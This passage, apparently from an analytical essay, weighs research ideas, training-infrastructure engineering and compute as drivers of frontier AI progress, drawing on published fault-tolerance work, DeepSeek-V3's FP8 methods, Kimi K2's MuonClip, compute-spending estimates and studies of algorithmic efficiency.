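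In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%, so the same chips did about 1.8 times as much useful training. By comparison, Reflection AI takes a change to the model seriously once it saves more than 5% of compute. A lab with 100,000 GPUs and the old system would need several very good ideas to match the gain from this one piece of engineering.

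The comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' contribution, because they were recovering a loss that the larger cluster had caused. Meta's 32,000-GPU job already had an effective training time of 95% to 97% with ordinary restarts, so even a perfect system could have added only about 5%. Engineers who can keep a job running are a bottleneck for a lab that has just made a large jump in scale, but much less of one for a lab that has been at the same scale for a year. Engineers who can raise hardware utilization have more room for improvement at any scale, because even a job that never stops may use only a fifth of its chips' peak computing rate.

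### Faults that look like bad ideas

A crash is easy to notice, but sometimes the job keeps running while the model gets worse, and nobody can tell at first whether the method or a machine is at fault. When the model's error suddenly jumps, which is called a loss spike, researchers often skip the batch of data that seems to have caused it or change settings such as the learning rate, but neither helps if the cause is a faulty chip.

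Wan and colleagues counted the causes of common symptoms in a month of ByteDance jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs. In four cases, the software reported NaN ("not a number") where a value such as the loss should have been. Infrastructure caused three of these, and code written by ByteDance's engineers caused one. The engineers' code also caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, which look like a hardware problem. An engineer who always blamed the machines, or always blamed the code, would often have been wrong.

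The worst case is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without any error message. Averaging the gradients then spreads the mistake to every replica before the loss looks odd. At Meta, corruption or other numerical trouble was involved in 37 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job, or 5.5% of the total. Some took days to investigate, and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines.

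In one of these cases, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion, all in one expert in one layer, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers knew which part of the model each server held, so they traced the damaged parameters to a server and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They also wrote a program to catch faulty servers in future. It runs the same small training job on a server several times, with the same data and all randomness switched off, and checks that the saved results are identical, as they would be on a healthy machine.

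This only works if the fault shows up in a small job. ByteDance has a method for faults that appear only under the conditions of the real one. If one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is corrupting data, the software divides them into six groups of four neighbours and reruns a shortened version of the job on each group. It then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and runs the shortened job again. If the group with machines 12 to 15 shows the fault in the first round and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 shows it in the second, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. The shortened job keeps the original tensor and pipeline arrangement, so the fault has a fair chance of reappearing.

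In Lockwood's partial transcript of a video in which OpenAI's team discusses training GPT-4.5, the chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says that no single cluster had enough compute. The team had to train across several clusters and change how it managed the job's state. It did very large trial runs beforehand, but the real run still began so slowly that the estimated time to finish was at one point about two years. The run sped up a great deal once the engineers had fixed a few of the problems.

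One problem was a crash that occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps. Since a job of this size crashes for many reasons, the team could easily have just restarted it each time. A member of the team said in the video that the crash was "very easy to dismiss" and that they kept investigating it as a matter of discipline. OpenAI ran most of its calculations on GPU programs written in Triton, a language for writing fast GPU programs. In rare cases where speed hardly mattered, the code used standard functions from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up numbers, as the cause in what is apparently the same case. It reports that the fault led to silent errors in the results and took extensive debugging to isolate.

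The bug was in addition, which nobody would suspect first, and few other PyTorch users could have found it for OpenAI. Suppose it occurred once every thousand steps on a cluster of 20,000 chips, and each chip was equally likely to trigger it. Someone with eight chips would then see it about once every 2.5 million steps. At 20 seconds a step, which is typical of Meta's largest jobs, that is more than a year and a half of continuous training. That person would reasonably blame a single crash on bad luck.

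Engineers who can track down such faults also make a lab less dependent on its researchers' taste, because a failed experiment is then better evidence against the idea it tested.

### How much a playbook can teach

Much of this knowledge is now public, so new engineers can read about mistakes that earlier engineers made. ByteDance and Meta have published their methods in enough detail for other engineers to imitate them. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of course slides, draws on real runs on the laboratory's machines to teach checkpointing and automatic restarts to people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models.

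Software also does more of the routine work of handling failures, so someone who spent 2022 learning to do it by hand has lost part of that advantage. In 19 jobs that used at least 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues found that removing a machine that had failed an automatic check solved about 33% of failures, trying again solved 23%, and going back to an earlier version of the code solved 9%. Only about 1% needed the search by overlapping groups. Meta has a tool that finds the machine holding up a stalled job. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

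Public knowledge is best for faults that stop the job cleanly, but even there it has gaps. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight ways of surviving crashes across seven training arrangements, and according to its introduction, no earlier published study had compared such methods on the same cluster. It doesn't cover silent corruption or machines that slow down without crashing, which were the faults that were hardest for Meta and ByteDance to diagnose.

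Engineers also need a cluster that very few people can use to learn some lessons. They could not have learned from a job on 16,000 GPUs that opening connections would take twelve times as long on 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues wanted to repeat their measurements of restart times at full scale, because some of the steps vary a lot, but the runs were too expensive. They tested their recovery method's effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs, extrapolated from there, and found no significant harm to the final model. If even Meta has to economize on such tests, an engineer elsewhere has little chance of running them.

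Meta simulated a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors before the GPUs were available, skipping the arithmetic. Engineers found that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and reduced this to 0.7 seconds. The real cluster later took the same time. This is good evidence that some of the skill doesn't depend on access to a giant machine. But the method can't find faults in the code that runs on the GPUs, so it would probably have missed OpenAI's bug.

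Judging a live run is harder to practise on an imitation. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. They thought a lower share of false alarms would have meant they weren't looking closely enough. Stopping for every alarm would waste the whole cluster's time, but ignoring a real one could damage weeks of work. Engineers learn which alarms to take seriously by seeing how real runs turn out, and a lab may have only a few such runs a year.

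This experience is rare mainly because few people have had the chance to get it. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier and had learned quickly by working with the right colleagues. The London job at Anthropic includes documenting systems, debugging methods and lessons learned, so the company evidently expects its engineers to learn much of this from one another, even if it doubts that they could easily take the knowledge elsewhere. A lab that already has a large cluster and some veterans can therefore train more engineers in a few years. A new lab has neither and must hire from its rivals, so the shortage limits it much more.

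The veterans' knowledge also goes out of date. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on quite the same systems as GPT-4, and Tootoonchian said that the next tenfold increase would require a new kind of fault tolerance, designed together with the training job. Each jump in scale creates work that has no established method yet. But Luan pointed out that a change of method can also wipe out an established lab's advantage. When labs moved from text-only models to ones that also take in images, they had to throw away many of their optimizations for text, and he thinks this helped Google catch up with OpenAI.

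## The case that the two skills cannot be separated, or that compute is the limit

Some people reject the choice between ideas and engineering, either because they think the most useful staff do both or because they think labs run short of chips before they run short of either skill.

### People who do both

Anthropic says on its careers page that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering", and that all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. But the page is recruitment material, and it also advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. The company apparently still looks for different strengths when it hires, even if it mixes the work afterwards.

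Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a team that studies what happens inside models and whose members switch between research and engineering. The team trained small networks on data that had to be in random order. Shuffling the data was trivial while it fitted on one GPU, but became a serious problem as it grew to 100 terabytes. The team solved this by extending a method from a blog post. The solution took no new scientific idea, but the research could not have grown without it. Because many ideas fail, the team builds better infrastructure only once an idea has shown some success.

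The post calls the two kinds of work "inseparable", but it was written to recruit engineers, and it predicts that engineering will be one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability. So people can find the two skills inseparable in their daily work and still want more of one than the other.

If everyone at a lab were equally good at coming up with ideas and at training engineering, neither skill would stay scarcer for long. People would move to whichever work had the larger backlog, and any remaining shortage would be of people in general. Actual staff are less flexible because, as Joseph said, very few people understand the whole system.

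### DeepSeek-V3's cheap arithmetic

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which have slower connections between chips to comply with export rules. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company did most of the multiplication in FP8, a format that stores a number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. In theory, this doubles the speed of the arithmetic.

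An 8-bit number covers a narrow range. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software usually rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits. If that number is a million times a typical one, the typical one becomes about 0.0004 and rounds to zero. DeepSeek instead limited the effect of an extreme value to a small group of numbers, by giving a separate scale to each group of 128 neighbouring activations (the intermediate values a model computes) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

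The chips also add imprecisely. An H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it sums FP8 products, and in DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. So the engineers moved each partial sum to slower, more precise circuits after every 128 terms. The groups also had 128 members, so the software could apply each group's scale at the same time with little extra computation. This required the method for representing numbers and the method for running the chip to fit each other.

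DeepSeek kept higher precision for sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router. When it tried a simpler way of grouping the gradients that pass back through the model, training diverged, or broke down, on a model with 16 billion parameters. The final method kept the loss within 0.25% of the loss from ordinary 16-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

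V3's experts were on different servers, and moving tokens between them took about as long as the computation. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule pairs two pieces of work so that the chips compute on one while the data for the other is moving, which can nearly halve the average time per piece.

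DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Connections inside a server were about three times as fast as those between servers, so the company limited each token to experts on at most four servers. This decision required knowing enough about the network to see why a limit would help, and enough about the model to judge whether it would do harm.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an idea that failed this kind of test. DeepSeek devised another 8-bit format, which spaces numbers logarithmically. Models of about 7 billion parameters trained more accurately with it than with the standard FP8 formats. But converting numbers to and from it during communication could have added 50% to 100% overhead, so DeepSeek did not use it.

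These techniques are good evidence that a lab must combine ideas and engineering, but weaker evidence that one person must have both skills. Zhao and colleagues credit the FP8 work to "deep collaboration between our infrastructure and algorithm teams", so DeepSeek evidently had two teams. Its report lists their members together under the heading "Research & Engineering", so outsiders can't tell how many people could have worked in either team.

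### Kimi K2's runaway scores

Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, wanted to train the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) with Muon, a recent optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters). Models learned more from each token with Muon than with AdamW, the usual choice, and Moonshot valued this because good training text was running short.

The problem arose in attention, the part of the model that lets one token draw on others. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a key for another. It combines them into a score

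s = (q · k)/√d

where q is the query, k is the key and d is their length. A higher score gives the second token more influence. When Moonshot trained a medium-sized model with Muon, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually cause loss spikes and sometimes make training diverge.

Existing remedies did not work well. One caps the score after the model has computed it, but the queries and keys can still grow too large. Another rescales the keys, but Kimi K2 uses a memory-saving kind of attention that never builds the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot's team had to know how the model would run after training to rule this remedy out.

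Their own remedy, QK-Clip, acts on the parameters. After each update, the software looks at the largest score S that each head produced in that step. If S is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software computes

γ = τ/S

and multiplies the parameters that produce the queries by √γ, and those that produce the keys by √γ as well. The score contains the product of the two, so it shrinks by γ and returns to τ. If S was 400, then γ is 1/4 and both sets of parameters are halved. The same tokens would now score 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. Only a few heads had runaway scores, so the software leaves the others alone. All heads share one part of the key, and the software does not touch that part. It applies the whole correction to the matching part of the query instead.

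Moonshot called the combination of Muon and this correction MuonClip. During Kimi K2's training, the largest scores quickly rose to 100 and stayed there, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the steps. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Nobody trained Kimi K2 without MuonClip's correction for comparison, but the medium-sized run is a fair indication of what the correction prevented.

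MuonClip is close to what Amodei meant by a valuable secret that fits in a few lines of code. The mathematics is simple enough that a good student could have derived it once someone had stated the problem. But the team could state the problem only after a fairly large training run went wrong and they traced the failure to the attention mechanism. It is hard to say whether the diagnosis or the formula took the scarcer skill, and the same people may well have done both.

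Other developers could then copy the formula, but they still had engineering to do. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a later mixture-of-experts model, names three systems problems the developers had to solve to use Muon with this correction: dividing the optimizer's calculations among chips without repeating them, monitoring the scores with little overhead, and fitting the optimizer's data into memory. In *Musec* (2026), Liu, Wang and Luo object that clipping methods have to be adapted to each architecture and don't directly address instability in every part of a model. They change Muon itself so that it limits only the unusually strong parts of an update, instead of making all parts about equally strong. Two of them work at universities, so at least some of the search for ideas can continue outside frontier labs after a lab has published the problem.

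### How labs spend their compute

If compute is the limit, labs should be using a lot of it to find out what works. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 how OpenAI had used its compute the year before. Journalists had seen investor documents that put spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. It combined the two categories because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs from chip rental prices and estimates of each released model's size or training time.

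*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that those runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the total. It also estimates shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The estimates have wide margins of error. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 also excludes earlier research and experiments, as its report states.

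The other 90% of OpenAI's spending included producing artificial training data and training models that the company never released, as well as testing ideas. Heavy spending on experiments also doesn't prove that a lab is short of compute for them, because a lab with plenty of compute could be running experiments its researchers barely need.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is short of compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports his complaint that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to launch features and invest in research. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, he suggests that the lab with the most compute will win if labs' models keep improving at about the same pace. But that condition assumes no lab pulls ahead through better ideas or engineering, which is the point in dispute.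 Brockman also has to justify very large compute purchases. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

Other leaders disagree about how much compute limits their labs. Hassabis has called it the biggest bottleneck, whereas Joseph ranked people and time as bigger constraints in 2024, and Sutskever thinks his small lab has enough compute for its research. Their labs have different amounts of compute and people, so they could all be right about their own.

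### Can more people make up for fewer chips?

Economists would ask how easily one input can replace the other. They measure this with the **elasticity of substitution**, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of compute to labour it uses when their relative price changes by 1%, if it keeps its costs as low as possible. A common formula for research output F is

F = (a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

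where K is research compute, L is labour and a is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the one in short supply eventually holds back progress however much the lab has of the other.

Suppose a lab has one unit each of labour and compute, a is one half, and output is 1. The table shows its output if it adds only labour.

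| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2. When it is 0, extra people achieve nothing without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for frontier labs. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress rapidly without more chips, but the estimate is also relevant to human researchers. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of compute and how much compute went to research. They then examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

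Their first version treats all compute alike and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. Their second counts experiments near the size of the best models, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The number of these is

E = x × (research compute/training compute)

where x is how many times further the compute goes because researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a frontier model takes 10 units to train and a lab has 100 units for research, it can afford 10 full-sized experiments. If both figures grow tenfold, it has ten times the compute but still only 10 experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

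The opposite results come from the same trend, in which wages became a smaller share of the companies' research spending. Over the same years, a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on compute as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies that spend a growing share on something despite its rising price probably can't do without it.

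Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Being wrong by the same factor every year would matter little, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch's figures also cast doubt on the assumption, since they leave roughly nine times as much compute for everything else as for final training runs, though Epoch's final runs are a narrower category than OpenAI's training budget.

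The first result, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. The second result stayed close to zero or below it in every check, but none of the checks changed the most important assumption.

The question was still open in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour and several uses of compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that compute for experiments could limit progress but leaves its role to later research. Even a reliable value of σ wouldn't settle whether ideas or engineering skill is scarcer, because Whitfill and Wu measure labour by total headcount, which combines people with either skill and also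 includes sales staff.

### Why a shortage of chips makes skill more valuable

People who stress ideas or engineering can accept that compute is limited and answer that this is why their skill matters. The number of improvements a lab finds in a month is roughly

(C × u/c) × p

where C is the compute its chips could deliver at full speed, u is the share that becomes useful calculation, c is the useful calculation that an experiment needs, and p is the share of experiments that find an improvement. With C = 1,000, u = 50%, c = 10 and p = 10%, the lab finds five improvements. A fifth more chips would give it six. So would engineers who raised u to 60%, or researchers whose better taste raised p to 12%.

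Skill is therefore worth more to a lab with a larger compute bill. By Epoch's figures, using research and training compute 10% more efficiently would have saved OpenAI $500 million in 2024, about as much as all its final runs cost. Such savings are probably possible because, according to Denain and Wu, experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and people stop to debug them. Researchers can also reduce c by learning to trust smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu themselves say that labs can replace some compute by designing and choosing experiments more carefully.

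DeepSeek had just over 2,000 GPUs because of policy constraints, and it designed V3 around the weaknesses of those chips. It didn't have enough compute to test every technique at full size, so it did most of its testing on small models.

If a lab's engineers have already removed most of the waste, though, adding a thousand chips may do more good than hiring another ten engineers.

### Three questions that divide the positions

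Much of the disagreement depends on where past gains came from. If most came from new methods that work at any size, ideas deserve more of the credit; if most came from larger runs, compute and the engineers who made those runs possible deserve more. DeepSeek-V3 and MuonClip show why gains are hard to attribute. The FP8 arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3 makes each calculation faster without reducing the number of calculations, so it would not show up in a measure of algorithmic efficiency that counts calculations. MuonClip would count as a better method under the same measure, even though it took a large run to reveal the problem it fixes.

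People also disagree about what goes wrong when a lab lacks one of the skills. A lab with strong engineers and poor ideas should train reliable models that are no better than its rivals', while one with good ideas and weak engineers should lose time to broken runs and reject good ideas because of bugs. If compute is the real limit, neither lab should suffer much from losing a few people, and both should improve quickly when they get more chips. Labs rarely lose just one skill, so outsiders have to look for setbacks whose cause is reasonably clear.

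The last disagreement is over which skill is easier to replace. Published ideas spread fast. Reflection AI balanced Beam's experts with the kind of biases that DeepSeek had introduced in V3. Motif's developers took MuonClip's formula from Moonshot but had to build much of the supporting software themselves, which suggests that engineering is harder to copy. But copying a published idea doesn't replace the person who will come up with the next one, and a lab can also copy a good deal of engineering when companies publish their code, as DeepSeek did for its FP8 arithmetic. Who belongs in the critical pool depends on how long it takes to replace them, whether by hiring, training or software.

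## How much measured progress came from ideas and how much from scale

Labs improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so researchers have had to estimate how much each contributed to progress.

### Effective compute

If a new method reaches a given test score with a tenth of an older method's compute, its algorithmic efficiency is ten times as high. Multiplying a model's training compute C by its efficiency A, measured against the older method, gives its **effective compute**, which is how much the older method would have needed to do as well:

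effective compute = A × C

Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a log scale. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, compute's share of the growth is

log g/(log g + log h)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and compute accounts for log 5/log 15, or about 59%, of that growth. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, compute's share falls to about 47%. Doubling the efficiency estimate therefore makes efficiency the larger contributor, and published estimates differ by much more than a factor of two.

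Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a measure of capability that would work over many years, because most tests soon become too easy. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each test a difficulty, and it predicts a score of about 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed that

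capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, since compute is the main difference between them. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

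e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Allowing for this and for statistical error, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. With compute growing fivefold a year, that puts compute's share of progress anywhere from 100% down to 29%. Ho and colleagues also looked at the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, and got a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

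*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. For each level on an index of ten tests, the analysis fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, to show how fast the compute requirement fell. The weighted average across levels is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Considering other evidence as well, the post's author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

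This rate measures how fast developers catch up, that is, learn to match existing capabilities with less compute. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that somebody else used.

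The method is also noisy. Individual levels gave rates from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. The author removed them and got an average of 44× and the same median, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers may train newer models specifically to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models get some of their performance from extra compute when they answer, which the estimate leaves out.

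In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's own guess is growth of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also describes Parker Whitfill's criticism of one of his earlier studies, which assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell from published scores whether compute or methods made their models better.

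### Two large changes and many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which improvements produced the overall rate of progress. They changed parts of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They varied the activation functions (the simple formulas that artificial neurons apply), the positional encoding (which tells the model where each token is), normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference.

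They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which many language models used before 2017. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, were worth a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so multiplying published improvements together will overestimate progress. Including other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76. Ho's earlier study had estimated a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

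Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

The scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c shows why the gap keeps growing. Suppose the LSTM and the transformer have the same floor c but different exponents, b₁ for the LSTM and b₂ for the transformer. Setting their losses equal gives the compute that the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C. Dividing that by C gives the transformer's gain:

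gain = K × C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

where K is a constant. If b₂/b₁ were 1.3, the gain would double with every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the fitted curves to 2023's large training runs and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain. They attribute a further 3.7-fold gain to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and 2.6-fold to all the smaller changes together. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a log scale, the transformer and the better rule account for 88% of the total.

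The better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, comes from a 2022 paper that found model size and data should grow equally. An influential 2020 paper had advised putting most extra compute into larger models. Later researchers traced that advice to small test models, a warm-up period that didn't change with model size, and a failure to count some parameters. This correction looks more like what Joseph called careful science of the basics than like a new idea, though it changed how labs designed their models.

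These numbers are extrapolated from models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters to a run about a million times larger than most of the experiments. Epoch AI described an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating". The two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than estimated, but the total remains 6.5 times smaller than Ho's earlier figure. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

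If the result is roughly right, it weakens the distinction between ideas and scale. A handful of researchers proposed the transformer in 2017, but its measured gain kept growing because labs kept building larger models. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. So some of the yearly progress that researchers attribute to algorithms would have stopped if training runs had stopped growing. The larger runs would also have achieved much less with LSTMs, so dividing progress on a log scale can't show how much of this shared gain to credit to ideas and how much to scale.

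The result also bears on Sutskever's claim that researchers can prove a good idea on a few chips. The transformer's gain was large enough to notice in a small experiment, but the experiment gave no sign that the gain would eventually reach 352. Another idea might look useless until the models are large. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by University of Chicago researchers who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

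### How gains shrink when somebody checks them

Optimizers are a good test of how reliable smaller claims are. Researchers have repeatedly claimed that new ones train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. For most of the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They used these results to predict good settings for the largest model. They measured each optimizer's speed by working out how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

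None of the alternative optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Many of the original speedup claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for several new optimizers.

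Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think the speed advantage may also shrink at larger sizes because of poor tuning. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

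Comparisons between a new idea and a baseline are delicate because loss falls very slowly with compute, with an exponent that may be as small as 0.05. At that exponent, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a change in compute about 20 (1/0.05) times as large. A 2% difference in loss then looks like a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly undertuned baseline can make an ordinary idea look like a major advance.

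Neither team tested models near frontier size. Moonshot's success with a version of Muon on Kimi K2 shows that the optimizer can work on a very large model, but it doesn't show how AdamW would have done. Researchers had plenty of proposals for new optimizers but lacked a reliable way to tell which ones were better and how to set them up on a larger model. This supports the view that judgment is scarcer than ideas, though some of the credit also belongs to careful experimental work that many people would call engineering.

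### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model's methods were about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs have a lot in common. Ho thinks better training data explains a large part of this. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* describes a similar argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, who objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". According to Epoch AI's summary of his evidence, developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Developers also spend a great deal on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, reported revenue of over $1 billion.

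Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The earliest collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest contained pages from a much larger part of the web, selected by a trained classifier as likely to improve a model.

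On a set of ten fairly easy tests, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. Because the improvements overlapped, using the newest data and the newest recipe together made training about 15 times as efficient over the whole period, or about 1.57 times per year, compared with 44 times if the gains had multiplied.

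The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, well under a hundred-thousandth of the number in DeepSeek-V3's training run, and Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, but large models need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because the tests consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

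Gains from better data are hard to credit to either ideas or engineering. Training a classifier to find useful pages is a new method, so it counts as an idea. Running it over a large part of the web without losing or duplicating pages is engineering. A lab can also buy data from a supplier, and to the extent that it does, it needs neither exceptional researchers nor exceptional training engineers.

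### What companies know that others don't

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, wanted to separate methods that everyone shares from advantages that one company keeps. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They estimated each model's compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted the equation

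ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

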